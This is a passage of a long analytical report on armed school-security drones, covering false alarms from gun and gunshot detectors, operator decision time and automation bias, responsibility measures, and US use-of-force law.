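Shootings will most likely fall somewhat while other uses of force rise. The departments and the elected officials who approve the trial should therefore decide beforehand how many additional shocks they would accept for each shooting prevented. Otherwise, both sides could cite the same numbers as proof that they were right.

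## How often automated threat detectors are wrong

A drone can stop an attacker only after an alarm is raised, and the alarm may be false. Mithril's system relies on a teacher to press a button. Axon's 2022 plan for schools also relied on software that monitors security cameras, and many American schools and cities already use threat detectors to alert staff or police. Where figures are public, only a minority of these alerts led police to a confirmed threat.

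### From the sensor to the alarm

Camera-based gun detection uses a school's existing security cameras. The main suppliers are Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The software labels the objects in each video frame, for instance as a person, a dog or a possible gun, and estimates how likely a threat is. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, a human reviewer looks at the image and confirms or cancels the alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes Omnilert's staff doing this review, but schools can choose to do it themselves (Education Week, 2025).

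The alarm threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. Suppose the software gives a pistol in plain view a score of 95 out of 100, a phone held at an odd angle 65, and a pistol half hidden by a sleeve 60. A threshold of 80 avoids a false alarm over the phone but misses the half-hidden pistol. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches both pistols but also flags the phone. No threshold gets all three right, because the phone scores higher than the half-hidden pistol. Better software or sharper cameras can reduce both kinds of error, but whoever sets the threshold still has to trade one against the other.

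Even very accurate software produces many false alarms if it examines enough images. Baltimore County's schools connected more than 7,000 cameras to Omnilert. If the software checked one frame per second from each camera over an eight-hour day, it would examine about 200 million frames. One error per ten million frames would produce about 20 false detections a day, though many would be repeats of the same object.

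Reviewers can cancel false alarms, but they usually can't catch guns that the software missed. At ZeroEyes, the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software flags something.

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that many American cities use, picks up sudden loud noises with networks of outdoor microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a microphone 100 metres further from a shot picks it up about 0.3 seconds later. The software works out the location from these delays and the angle at which the sound arrives. An employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. This review should take less than 60 seconds.

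That is fast enough to send a patrol car, but it could take up half of the two minutes in which Mithril's chief executive says most of a school shooting happens. New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to locate shots to within 25 metres. Indoors, an error of that size could send a drone to the wrong classroom.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. They recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 alerts for which police recorded an outcome.

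New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of ShotSpotter alerts as shootings during the several months it covered in 2022 and 2023. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). ShotSpotter's reviewers had already dismissed most of the noises that the sensors picked up, so these figures cover only the alerts that passed human review.

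An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, because someone may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This is a fair objection to counting every unconfirmed alert as a mistake, but it assumes that the alerts are correct, so it doesn't show how accurate they are. Based on the New York figures for June 2023, anywhere from 13% to 95% of the alerts could have been real gunfire. For a drone operator, the low rate of confirmation matters more, because even a correct alert is weak evidence that the person now at that location fired.

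ShotSpotter also missed shootings. In Manhattan in February 2022, it sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 more. Its score under the contract is the number of alerts divided by the number of alerts plus missed and dismissed shootings, which comes to 78%, below the target of 90%. But the formula counts every alert as a success, even if nobody fired a gun, so another 200 false alerts would have raised the score to 91%.

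A fairer score would count only confirmed shootings. If police had confirmed a fifth of the 105 alerts, the highest confirmation rate in any month the auditors sampled, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30. February was ShotSpotter's worst month in Manhattan that year, and its contractual score rose above 90% in every borough in the first half of 2023. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later criticised the contract for rewarding over-reporting and not penalising false alarms.

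The main argument for ShotSpotter is that people often don't report gunfire. The Chicago inspector general cites a Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shootings led to an emergency call. But that study used ShotSpotter data to measure gunfire, so if many of the alerts were false, people reported a larger share of the real shootings than that. ShotSpotter also saves some time. In June 2023, New York police reached the scene of its alerts an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor shootings reported by phone.

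### Evolv's scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. The company advertised that people could walk through without emptying their pockets. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items.

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and later stabbed a classmate. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo. The scanners had also missed an off-duty police officer's weapon and flagged a student's lunchbox. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but conceded it would still miss some and cause more false alarms. The district eventually replaced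 the scanners at the school with ordinary metal detectors.

Evolv advertised a favourable test by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well any commercial AI weapons detector works in schools or elsewhere.

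Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop making unsupported claims. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but only five of the 65 eligible districts asked to. The other districts may have thought the false alarms were worth it. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack.

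In November 2026, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a detector that analyses wifi signals because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

At a school entrance, a false alarm usually means that a guard searches a bag. Schools can tolerate many false alarms when each one delays a student by half a minute, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if each alarm led to an electric shock.

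### Guns that the software missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed one student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which did not detect the gun.

The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them, Musa reported for CNN. The company said in a statement to WPLN News that the school had connected only about a quarter of its cameras to the software. One connected camera was in the cafeteria but faced another part of the room. The company believes the shooter kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria. A student he shot is suing Omnilert.

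If Omnilert is right, better image recognition would not have helped, because the gun was never in the camera's view. More cameras might have detected the gun when the shooting began, but even that might have been too late. If the software and the reviewer had needed five seconds, and a drone had then confronted the attacker in 15 seconds, Mithril's goal, it would have arrived three seconds after the last shot.

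Omnilert says the same cafeteria camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn, and cites this as proof that the software worked. The software did find guns, but a drone with a standing instruction to use force on anyone with a gun would have attacked the officers.

People also make mistakes around working detectors. In April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed human error. A year later, another student at the same school wounded four people after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

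### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School near Baltimore while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The software sent the alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal still reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

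Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. CNN quoted Allen telling a local station that his first thought was "was I about to die?"

According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

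The more serious failure came after the reviewers corrected the software's mistake. Fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, had received the alert. The principal was supposed to receive it only for information, but opened the link in the text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

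The district said it had trained principals in person before switching on the system. Investigators could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

These changes would help, but they don't explain the police response. One of the people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, yet officers still responded to what the department called "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", although the alert had shown only a possible gun in a picture. It would be safer if only the reviewers saw an alert until they confirmed it, and if dispatchers had to check its status before sending armed officers. At Kenwood, waiting for the reviewers would have taken about two minutes.

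The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", Government Technology reported. This is partly fair, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for people to check. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so reviewers evidently stop most false alarms. But the system also included the arrangement that sent the principal an unreviewed alert.

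Allen is black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software doesn't consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes with one group than another without using race as an input. To find out whether this software does, investigators would have to compare its false alarm rates for students with different skin tones.

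### How rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any product. The Washington Post recorded 435 school shootings from 1999 to July 2026. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so those 27 years include about 2.7 million school-years, or about one shooting per 6,200 school-years.

A detector that caught every shooting and raised one false alarm per school per year would raise about 6,200 false alarms for each real attack. The chance that any particular alarm was real would be about 0.016%.

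| False alarms per school | False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Six a year | 37,000 | 0.003% |
| One a year | 6,200 | 0.016% |
| One every 100 years | 62 | 1.6% |
| One every 6,200 years | 1 | 50% |

The inputs are rough. The shooting count includes more than mass attacks, so the attacks that school drones are meant for are even rarer. But shootings may have become more common. Education Week counted 13 shootings with injuries or deaths in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 30 a year and nearly twice its tracker's long-run average of 16. At that rate, the second row would show about 3,300 false alarms per attack. Including private schools would raise that number. Nearly all alarms would still be false after any of these corrections.

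One false alarm a year may be too low an estimate. If Baltimore County's "thousands" of alerts were only 2,000, its 165 schools averaged about six alerts each per year before human review. Real guns, such as those police officers carry, may have triggered some of these alerts, but very few can have involved attacks.

If human reviewers cancelled 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept every real one, the false alarm rate would fall from one a year to one a century. Even then, only about one alarm in 63 would be real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, a district the size of Baltimore County could have only one false alarm every 38 years. Proving that a detector is that reliable would take a very large number of tests.

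### What an alarm can justify

A detector's alarm can justify a closer look. A school can reasonably lock its doors or send an unarmed camera drone even if the alarm is almost certainly false, because these steps do little harm and a real attack could kill many people. Firing a Taser or pepper gel is harder to justify because it harms whoever the software has picked out. On the figures above, a drone that fired on every alarm without human review would hit thousands of innocent people for each attacker.

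Waiting a few seconds for a reviewer may not be enough either. At Kenwood the reviewers took between one and two minutes. If the first alert had launched a drone that could confront a suspect in 15 seconds, the drone would have reached Allen before anyone cancelled the alert.

The decision to fire therefore needs evidence beyond the alarm, preferably a live view of the person attacking or about to attack someone. Independent sources can help greatly. Suppose the odds are 6,200 to 1 against a camera alert being real, and that gunshot sensors and a teacher's call would each wrongly support a false alert once in 100 times. If both support the alert, and neither ever misses a real attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 62%. That would be a strong reason to send the drone, but more than a third of such alerts would still be false.

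This calculation works only if the sources are independent. At Kenwood the principal, the school's police officer and the precinct all passed on the same alert, so their agreement added no evidence. An operator who checks the video after a gun alert isn't fully independent either, because the alert may affect what the operator sees. The Chicago inspector general found evidence that frequent ShotSpotter alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceived and treated people there.

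### Alarms from teachers

A teacher can recognise an attack that a camera misses, and can answer questions about it. If a teacher calls to say that a student has a gun, control room staff can ask whether the student has fired it, what the student is wearing and which way they went. Camera software that looks for objects can't supply most of this information.

But teachers make mistakes too. In a school with 100 staff, if each person pressed the panic button by mistake once in 100 years, the school would average one false alarm a year. A slammed door or a firework can sound like a shot, and frightened people may repeat what they have heard from others. Several calls from different rooms are better evidence than one, unless the callers are all reacting to the same noise or message.

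Hoax calls are also a problem, because the caller wants to provoke an armed response and can invent convincing details. A panic button that works only for staff inside the building stops most outsiders from raising a false alarm, though a student could still press one or borrow a teacher's phone. Mithril's staff check an alert before they send the drones to an attacker. If a drone reaches the corridor and its pilot sees students walking calmly to lunch, the pilot can call it off without hurting anyone.

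## Can a remote operator make a real decision in seconds?

If an alarm is false, the drone's operator is the last person who can stop the drone from hurting somebody. The operator may have to decide from only a few seconds of video, and software may already have picked out a suspect.

### When pressing a button is a decision

An operator who presses the fire button makes a real decision if they would have held fire had the facts been different, for instance if the person with the gun had been a plain-clothes officer. This is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test, applied to the operator instead of the machine. An operator who would have pressed the button either way has only carried out a decision already made by the software or by someone else.

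To pass the test, an operator needs:

- a view clear enough to show who the person is, what they are doing and who is nearby
- enough time to take that in
- knowledge of the rules on when force is allowed
- freedom to refuse
- a stop control that works until the weapon fires and, with a Taser, can also cut the current afterwards.

A company can teach pilots the rules in advance and test the stop control, but it is harder to guarantee that they are free to refuse. A pilot who holds fire while a gunman goes on killing will face harsh questions, and may expect more forgiveness for spraying the wrong student. Mithril could promise its pilots in writing not to punish a reasonable refusal, but they would still feel pressure to fire.

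It is also unclear who makes the decision. Facilities Dive reported that a company commander in Texas loads the school's map, issues a flight plan, coordinates with the school and police, and "makes decisions on engagement", while pilots fly the drones. According to the Washington Times, only a sworn school district officer may authorise force. Both could be true if the officer gives general permission and the commander chooses the person and the moment, but that permission would be close to a standing instruction.

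Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, warn about giving somebody a duty without the power to carry it out. They use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed for a system failure they could do little to prevent. A district officer who hears about the attack by phone and says yes could be in that position.

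### What fits into 15 seconds

Mithril wants a drone to confront the attacker within 15 seconds of the alert. It does not appear to have published times for each step, so the split below is an illustration. Only the first figure has a source. Chief executive Justin Marston said "we will be responding in five seconds" in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
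|---|---|---|
| Staff in Austin receive and check the alert | 5 | 5 |
| A drone launches and its video link opens | 2 | 7 |
| The pilot flies 50 metres at an average of 10 metres per second | 5 | 12 |
| The pilot finds the suspect and sees what they are doing | 3 | 15 |
| A second person confirms that firing is allowed | 3 | 18 |
| The pilot aims and fires | 2 | 20 |

On this budget the pilot has three seconds to look at the suspect before the deadline. If the attacker has moved to another corridor 50 metres away, the drone needs five more seconds to get there and misses the deadline. A pilot trying to meet it could save time only by looking less carefully, because the pilot can't shorten the launch or the flight.

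But the 15-second target is only for reaching the attacker. Mithril aims to incapacitate the attacker within about a minute, which leaves about another 45 seconds. At a demonstration in January, Marston gave a looser target of reaching an intruder in under a minute, according to Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026). The company could therefore give its pilots ten seconds to identify someone and still meet its goal for ending the attack.

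How much time the pilot needs depends on what the camera shows. Bill King, Mithril's co-founder, said that if a drone comes round a corner and finds someone shooting into classrooms, "we escalate a lot faster" (ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026)). That seems right, and this is the easiest case to judge because the pilot can see the attack. The case is harder if someone is standing still with a gun and nobody has fired, but the pilot can usually wait and talk.

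The decision is hardest when shots have been fired and the drone finds someone holding a gun but not firing. This could be the attacker between shots, an officer, or a teacher who has just taken the gun away. The pilot may not be able to tell which in three seconds. Sirens and strobe lights would help, since they do little harm if the pilot is wrong, and the person's reaction may reveal who they are. A sensible rule would let pilots use gel or ramming at once only against someone they can see attacking, and otherwise require them to start with noise, light and a spoken order.

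### The second person and the operator on the scene

In the table, the firing lock-out that Axon's ethics board wanted takes three seconds, including the supervisor's confirmation. The shooter at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so at that rate a three-second wait would allow about two more shots. This is a serious delay, but most of it can be avoided if the supervisor watches the video from launch and releases the lock as soon as the situation is clear, while the pilot is still flying or aiming.

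If the second person joins late, the lock-out prevents a fast response. Answering a phone, opening the video and asking what is going on could easily take 20 or 30 seconds. The school's own officer is a poor choice for this role because during an attack that officer should be running towards the shots, not watching a screen.

A colleague in the control room would be faster but would see only the same video as the pilot. Staffing is also a constraint. In late 2025 Mithril had a 12-member team working around the clock. If each person works 40 hours a week, an average of about three are on duty, although the company presumably schedules more during school hours. A commander, a pilot and a second person to confirm would occupy all three, leaving nobody for another drone or school.

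The board's other rule, that the operator be at the scene with a direct view of the drone and the suspect, would exclude Mithril's remote pilots. Laura Carno, the firearms trainer, doubted that the company could pilot the drones well from a civilian control centre "many states away", The Washington Times reported. Mithril could keep its remote pilots and give the lock-out to an officer at the school who can see the attacker, but the drone was supposed to act before such an officer arrived.

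The rule has a much smaller downside in the situation the board was considering, where officers have surrounded an armed person and cannot safely approach. Such standoffs can last for hours, and police can realistically have a supervisor, an operator behind cover and a direct view. The case for an on-scene operator is therefore strong in ordinary policing, but in a school, a drone can be used in the first minute only if it is controlled remotely.

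### Accepting the machine's advice

Mithril says AI doesn't operate its drones, but software can still influence the pilot. Volusia County, where Deltona High School is, already uses AI gun detection. King said it supplies "a location and a picture of the guy", for instance when someone takes a gun out of a truck in the car park. The pilot may therefore have a suspect's picture in mind before seeing anyone through the drone's camera.

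Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it with a task similar to an operator's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

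The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer on their own and so could not switch to it, which means the rate among those who started with the right answer must have been higher.

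The result suggests that training helps, but other differences between the groups may have contributed. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%. The difference between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI, but the cadets may differ in other ways too.

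Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This is reasonable if the description is true, but it means a manufacturer's exaggerated accuracy claims could make even well-trained operators less careful.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues recall the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The experiment counts correct advice as rejected in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this figure is hard to use because the number of trials suggests that it includes participants who already had the right answer and kept it.

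The experiment did not compare its seven-second limit with having no limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry.

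A drone pilot either fires or does not, so the frequency of errors matters more than their size. Earlier research on how time pressure affects that frequency is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

The effort needed to overrule the software seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. A drone's controls will produce the same problem if accepting the software's suspect takes one click and rejecting it takes three. Refusing to fire should take no more effort than firing, and the weapon should always stay locked if the operator does nothing.

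The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in it. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that found bias in such experts found much less of it. Professional drone pilots would probably do better than the public in the aircraft experiment.

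Their training could still teach them to trust the alert too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A typical drill includes an attacker, so a pilot who has flown a hundred drills has learned that the alert is right every time, but most real alerts will be false. Mithril should therefore run many drills in which there is no attacker, or in which the picture shows the wrong person, without telling the pilots which drills these are.

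### Split-second judgments and race

The best-known experiments on decisions to shoot use a simple video game. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll and colleagues showed participants pictures of black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and told them to "shoot" only the armed men. Participants shot armed black men faster than armed white men. When the researchers shortened the time limit to about 0.6 seconds, participants also shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men.

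Police officers do better at this game than civilians. When Correll's team tested officers in 2007, race affected their speed about as much as it did civilians', but it affected their mistakes less. In *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), James, James and Vila tested 80 officers with more realistic, life-size video scenarios and found the opposite bias. The officers took longer to shoot armed black suspects than armed white ones, and were less likely to shoot unarmed black suspects than unarmed white ones. They may have been especially careful because they knew researchers were watching.

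None of these experiments used a drone's camera or a less-lethal weapon. A pilot with three seconds has several times as long as the participants in the video game and isn't afraid of being shot, so racial bias may have less effect on the decision. But pilots may be less careful with pepper gel than officers are with bullets, because a mistake seems less serious. If the gun detector also raises more false alarms about black students, which nobody seems to have ruled out, those students would be at risk from both the detector's errors and the pilot's. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing pilots drone footage of actors of different races holding guns, phones and other objects, with and without an alert from the software.

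### A delayed and narrow picture

A remote pilot sees the corridor after a short delay, little of which is due to distance. A signal in optical fibre covers the roughly 1,600 kilometres between Austin and Deltona in about eight thousandths of a second. Compressing the video, sending it over the school's wireless link and displaying it probably take much longer.

If the total delay is a fifth of a second, a drone flying at 60 miles per hour is more than five metres past the position the pilot sees. Skilled pilots slow down and anticipate, but they can't anticipate a student stepping out of a doorway. Someone running at five metres per second moves a metre in that time, enough for gel aimed at the face to miss.

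Thirtyacre found in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* that technical delay worsens performance much as slow human decision-making does, and that the two compound each other. Dogfights are very different from school corridors, but the same should happen whenever a target reacts to the operator. Suppose an attacker drops the gun. The operator sees this a fifth of a second later and needs perhaps another half a second to react, and then the command to stop takes a little time to reach the drone. The weapon could hit someone who surrendered most of a second earlier. An officer on the scene also needs time to react, but doesn't face the extra delay.

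The link can also fail. DroneXL (2025) warns that thick walls, metal lockers and multiple floors interfere with radio signals, a particular risk when the pilots are in Austin. Marston told Community Impact that the drones use a private network separate from the internet and the school's wifi. That may protect them from hackers and congestion, but the final connection to a flying drone still has to be wireless. If the video freezes for two seconds, the person in view when it returns may not be the person the pilot was following. The controller should lock the weapon until the pilot has identified the suspect again.

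A camera also shows less than a person on the scene can see. With a 90-degree view, it leaves out three-quarters of the surroundings, including whoever is behind the drone. A wider lens covers more but makes distant objects smaller, so a phone and a pistol become harder to tell apart. At the Deltona demonstration, three drones circled the dummy together. Their cameras could cover one another's blind spots, but only if somebody watches all three feeds and can tell the pilot what is on them.

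### Does distance make operators callous?

Critics often say that remote weapons turn violence into a game. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, the school security consultant Curtis Lavarello described Mithril's system as "where gaming and school safety collide". Marston makes the same comparison as a selling point, telling Community Impact that when a gunman shoots down a drone, "we just spawn into the next drone like a video game".

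But Marston is describing indifference to the machine, and the critics worry about indifference to the person in front of it.

Military drone crews don't seem to be indifferent to killing on a screen. In *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014), Chappelle and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 operators. Although the rate was lower than is typical among troops returning from deployment, roughly 4% reported symptoms serious enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder.

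Distress among military drone crews is only modest evidence about school drone pilots. Distress after a strike doesn't show that an operator took care beforehand, and long hours and shift work also strain crews. Some crews watch a person for days before a strike and see the aftermath, while a school pilot would see a suspect for seconds. That leaves less time to become callous through routine, but also less time to notice that the suspect is a frightened 15-year-old. Because real attacks are rare, a pilot's habits will come almost entirely from drills against dummies and actors. Distance therefore seems a weaker objection to school drones than the lack of time and information.

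### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed the Responsibility Quantification model to calculate how much a human contributes to what a partly automated weapon does. In the model, the human's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known.

Let Y be the machine's advice, either "target" or "not a target", and let Z be what finally happens, either firing or not firing. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that is left for someone who already knows the advice. The human's share is then

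H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 if the operator always follows the advice, because the outcome is then known from the advice, and 1 if knowing the advice doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

Suppose that firing and not firing are equally likely, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and that the operator departs from the advice 5% of the time, whichever way it points. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits

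The operator's share is therefore about 29%. It falls to about 8% if the operator departs from the advice only 1% of the time, and reaches one half if the operator does so about 11% of the time.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human. The human and the machine each have their own evidence, and the human combines both in the best possible way. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, the human's share drops below 20%. If they are equally good, the human's share is between 40% and 60% when both are very accurate, and between 60% and 80% when they are not.

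These results are a problem for relying on a human in the loop. As the detector improves, a rational operator overrides it less often and contributes less, even though they still press the button every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding human involvement can be "misleading and futile".

They also found an exception that matters for less-lethal weapons. The human's share rises again if the human and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. In one example, where the machine was three times as good as the human, the human's share was under 10% when the human and the designers agreed on how bad each kind of mistake was. It was between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for firing differed by more than a factor of ten. A pilot who thinks hurting an innocent student is much worse than the software's settings imply would therefore still have real influence on what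 happens.

The simulation assumes an ideal operator, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and it ignores time. A pilot with three seconds may not be able to use any evidence beyond the picture the machine provides. The model can also give the same score to a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless somebody stops it.

A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't capture why an operator follows or rejects the advice. An operator who checks every case carefully and agrees each time scores 0, as does one who presses the button without looking. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100%, while one who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because the advice still predicts the outcome perfectly. The measure also doesn't account for the stakes. An operator who overrides the machine once in 100 cases gets a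 low score, even if that one case involved a police officer whom the software mistook for the attacker.

A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof that the human has stopped deciding. A better test is to give operators wrong advice on purpose. If the software points to the wrong person in 20 of 100 drills, an operator who is really deciding should refuse to fire in nearly all of those 20 and still stop the attacker in most of the other 80.

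## What use-of-force law requires when no officer is in danger

An operator who fires may later have to defend that decision in court. American judges would apply rules developed around officers who stood close to a suspect and feared for their own safety. A drone operator has no such fear, so one of the usual reasons for allowing police force does not apply.

### The Supreme Court's test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable seizures. Police seize a person when they deliberately use force to stop them, even if the force fails. Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts judge separate applications of force separately. An operator who shocks someone three times may therefore have to justify each shock, and a dangerous person may be helpless by the third.

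The Supreme Court set the main test, objective reasonableness, in Graham v. Connor (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Police slammed his head onto the bonnet, and he ended up with a broken foot.

Under Graham, judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether they resisted or fled. FLETC's *Part II*, a lesson from the centres that train American federal police, calls these factors "a checklist of possible justifications". Judges disregard the officer's motives and assess the force from the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, allowing for how often police must decide in a split second.

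Four years earlier, the Court had held in Tennessee v. Garner that police may use deadly force to stop an escape only if they have good reason to believe that the person threatens someone with death or serious injury. A Memphis officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence to escape, after stealing ten dollars and a purse from a house. Justice White wrote for the majority that the officer could not reasonably have thought the boy posed any threat. Courts don't normally treat a Taser as deadly force, so the Garner rule would rarely limit a Taser drone. It could limit Mithril's drones, because ramming someone's head at 60 miles per hour may well risk death or serious injury.

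In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ended some lower courts' practice of judging only the last moments before a shot, unanimously holding that courts must also consider relevant earlier events. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later began shooting, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because he was clinging to a moving car. The justices sent the case back to them.

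After Barnes, a court can examine why the operator launched the drone, how it approached and whether anyone gave a warning. Earlier events can also support the operator's case, such as the suspect stabbing someone a minute before. But the justices did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts. It is therefore unclear whether an operator can use the danger to justify a shock if the hovering drone frightened the person into running towards a classroom.

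### When a Taser is too much force

The Supreme Court has left the details of Taser law largely to the regional appeals courts. In Bryan v. MacPherson (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled on an officer's use of a Taser against Carl Bryan, a 21-year-old stopped for not wearing a seat belt. Bryan was agitated, but he wore only boxer shorts and trainers, stood about 20 feet away and threatened nobody. The officer fired the Taser, and Bryan fell on his face and broke four teeth. The court held that a Taser is a significant level of force, which only a strong public interest can justify, and that using it on Bryan was excessive.

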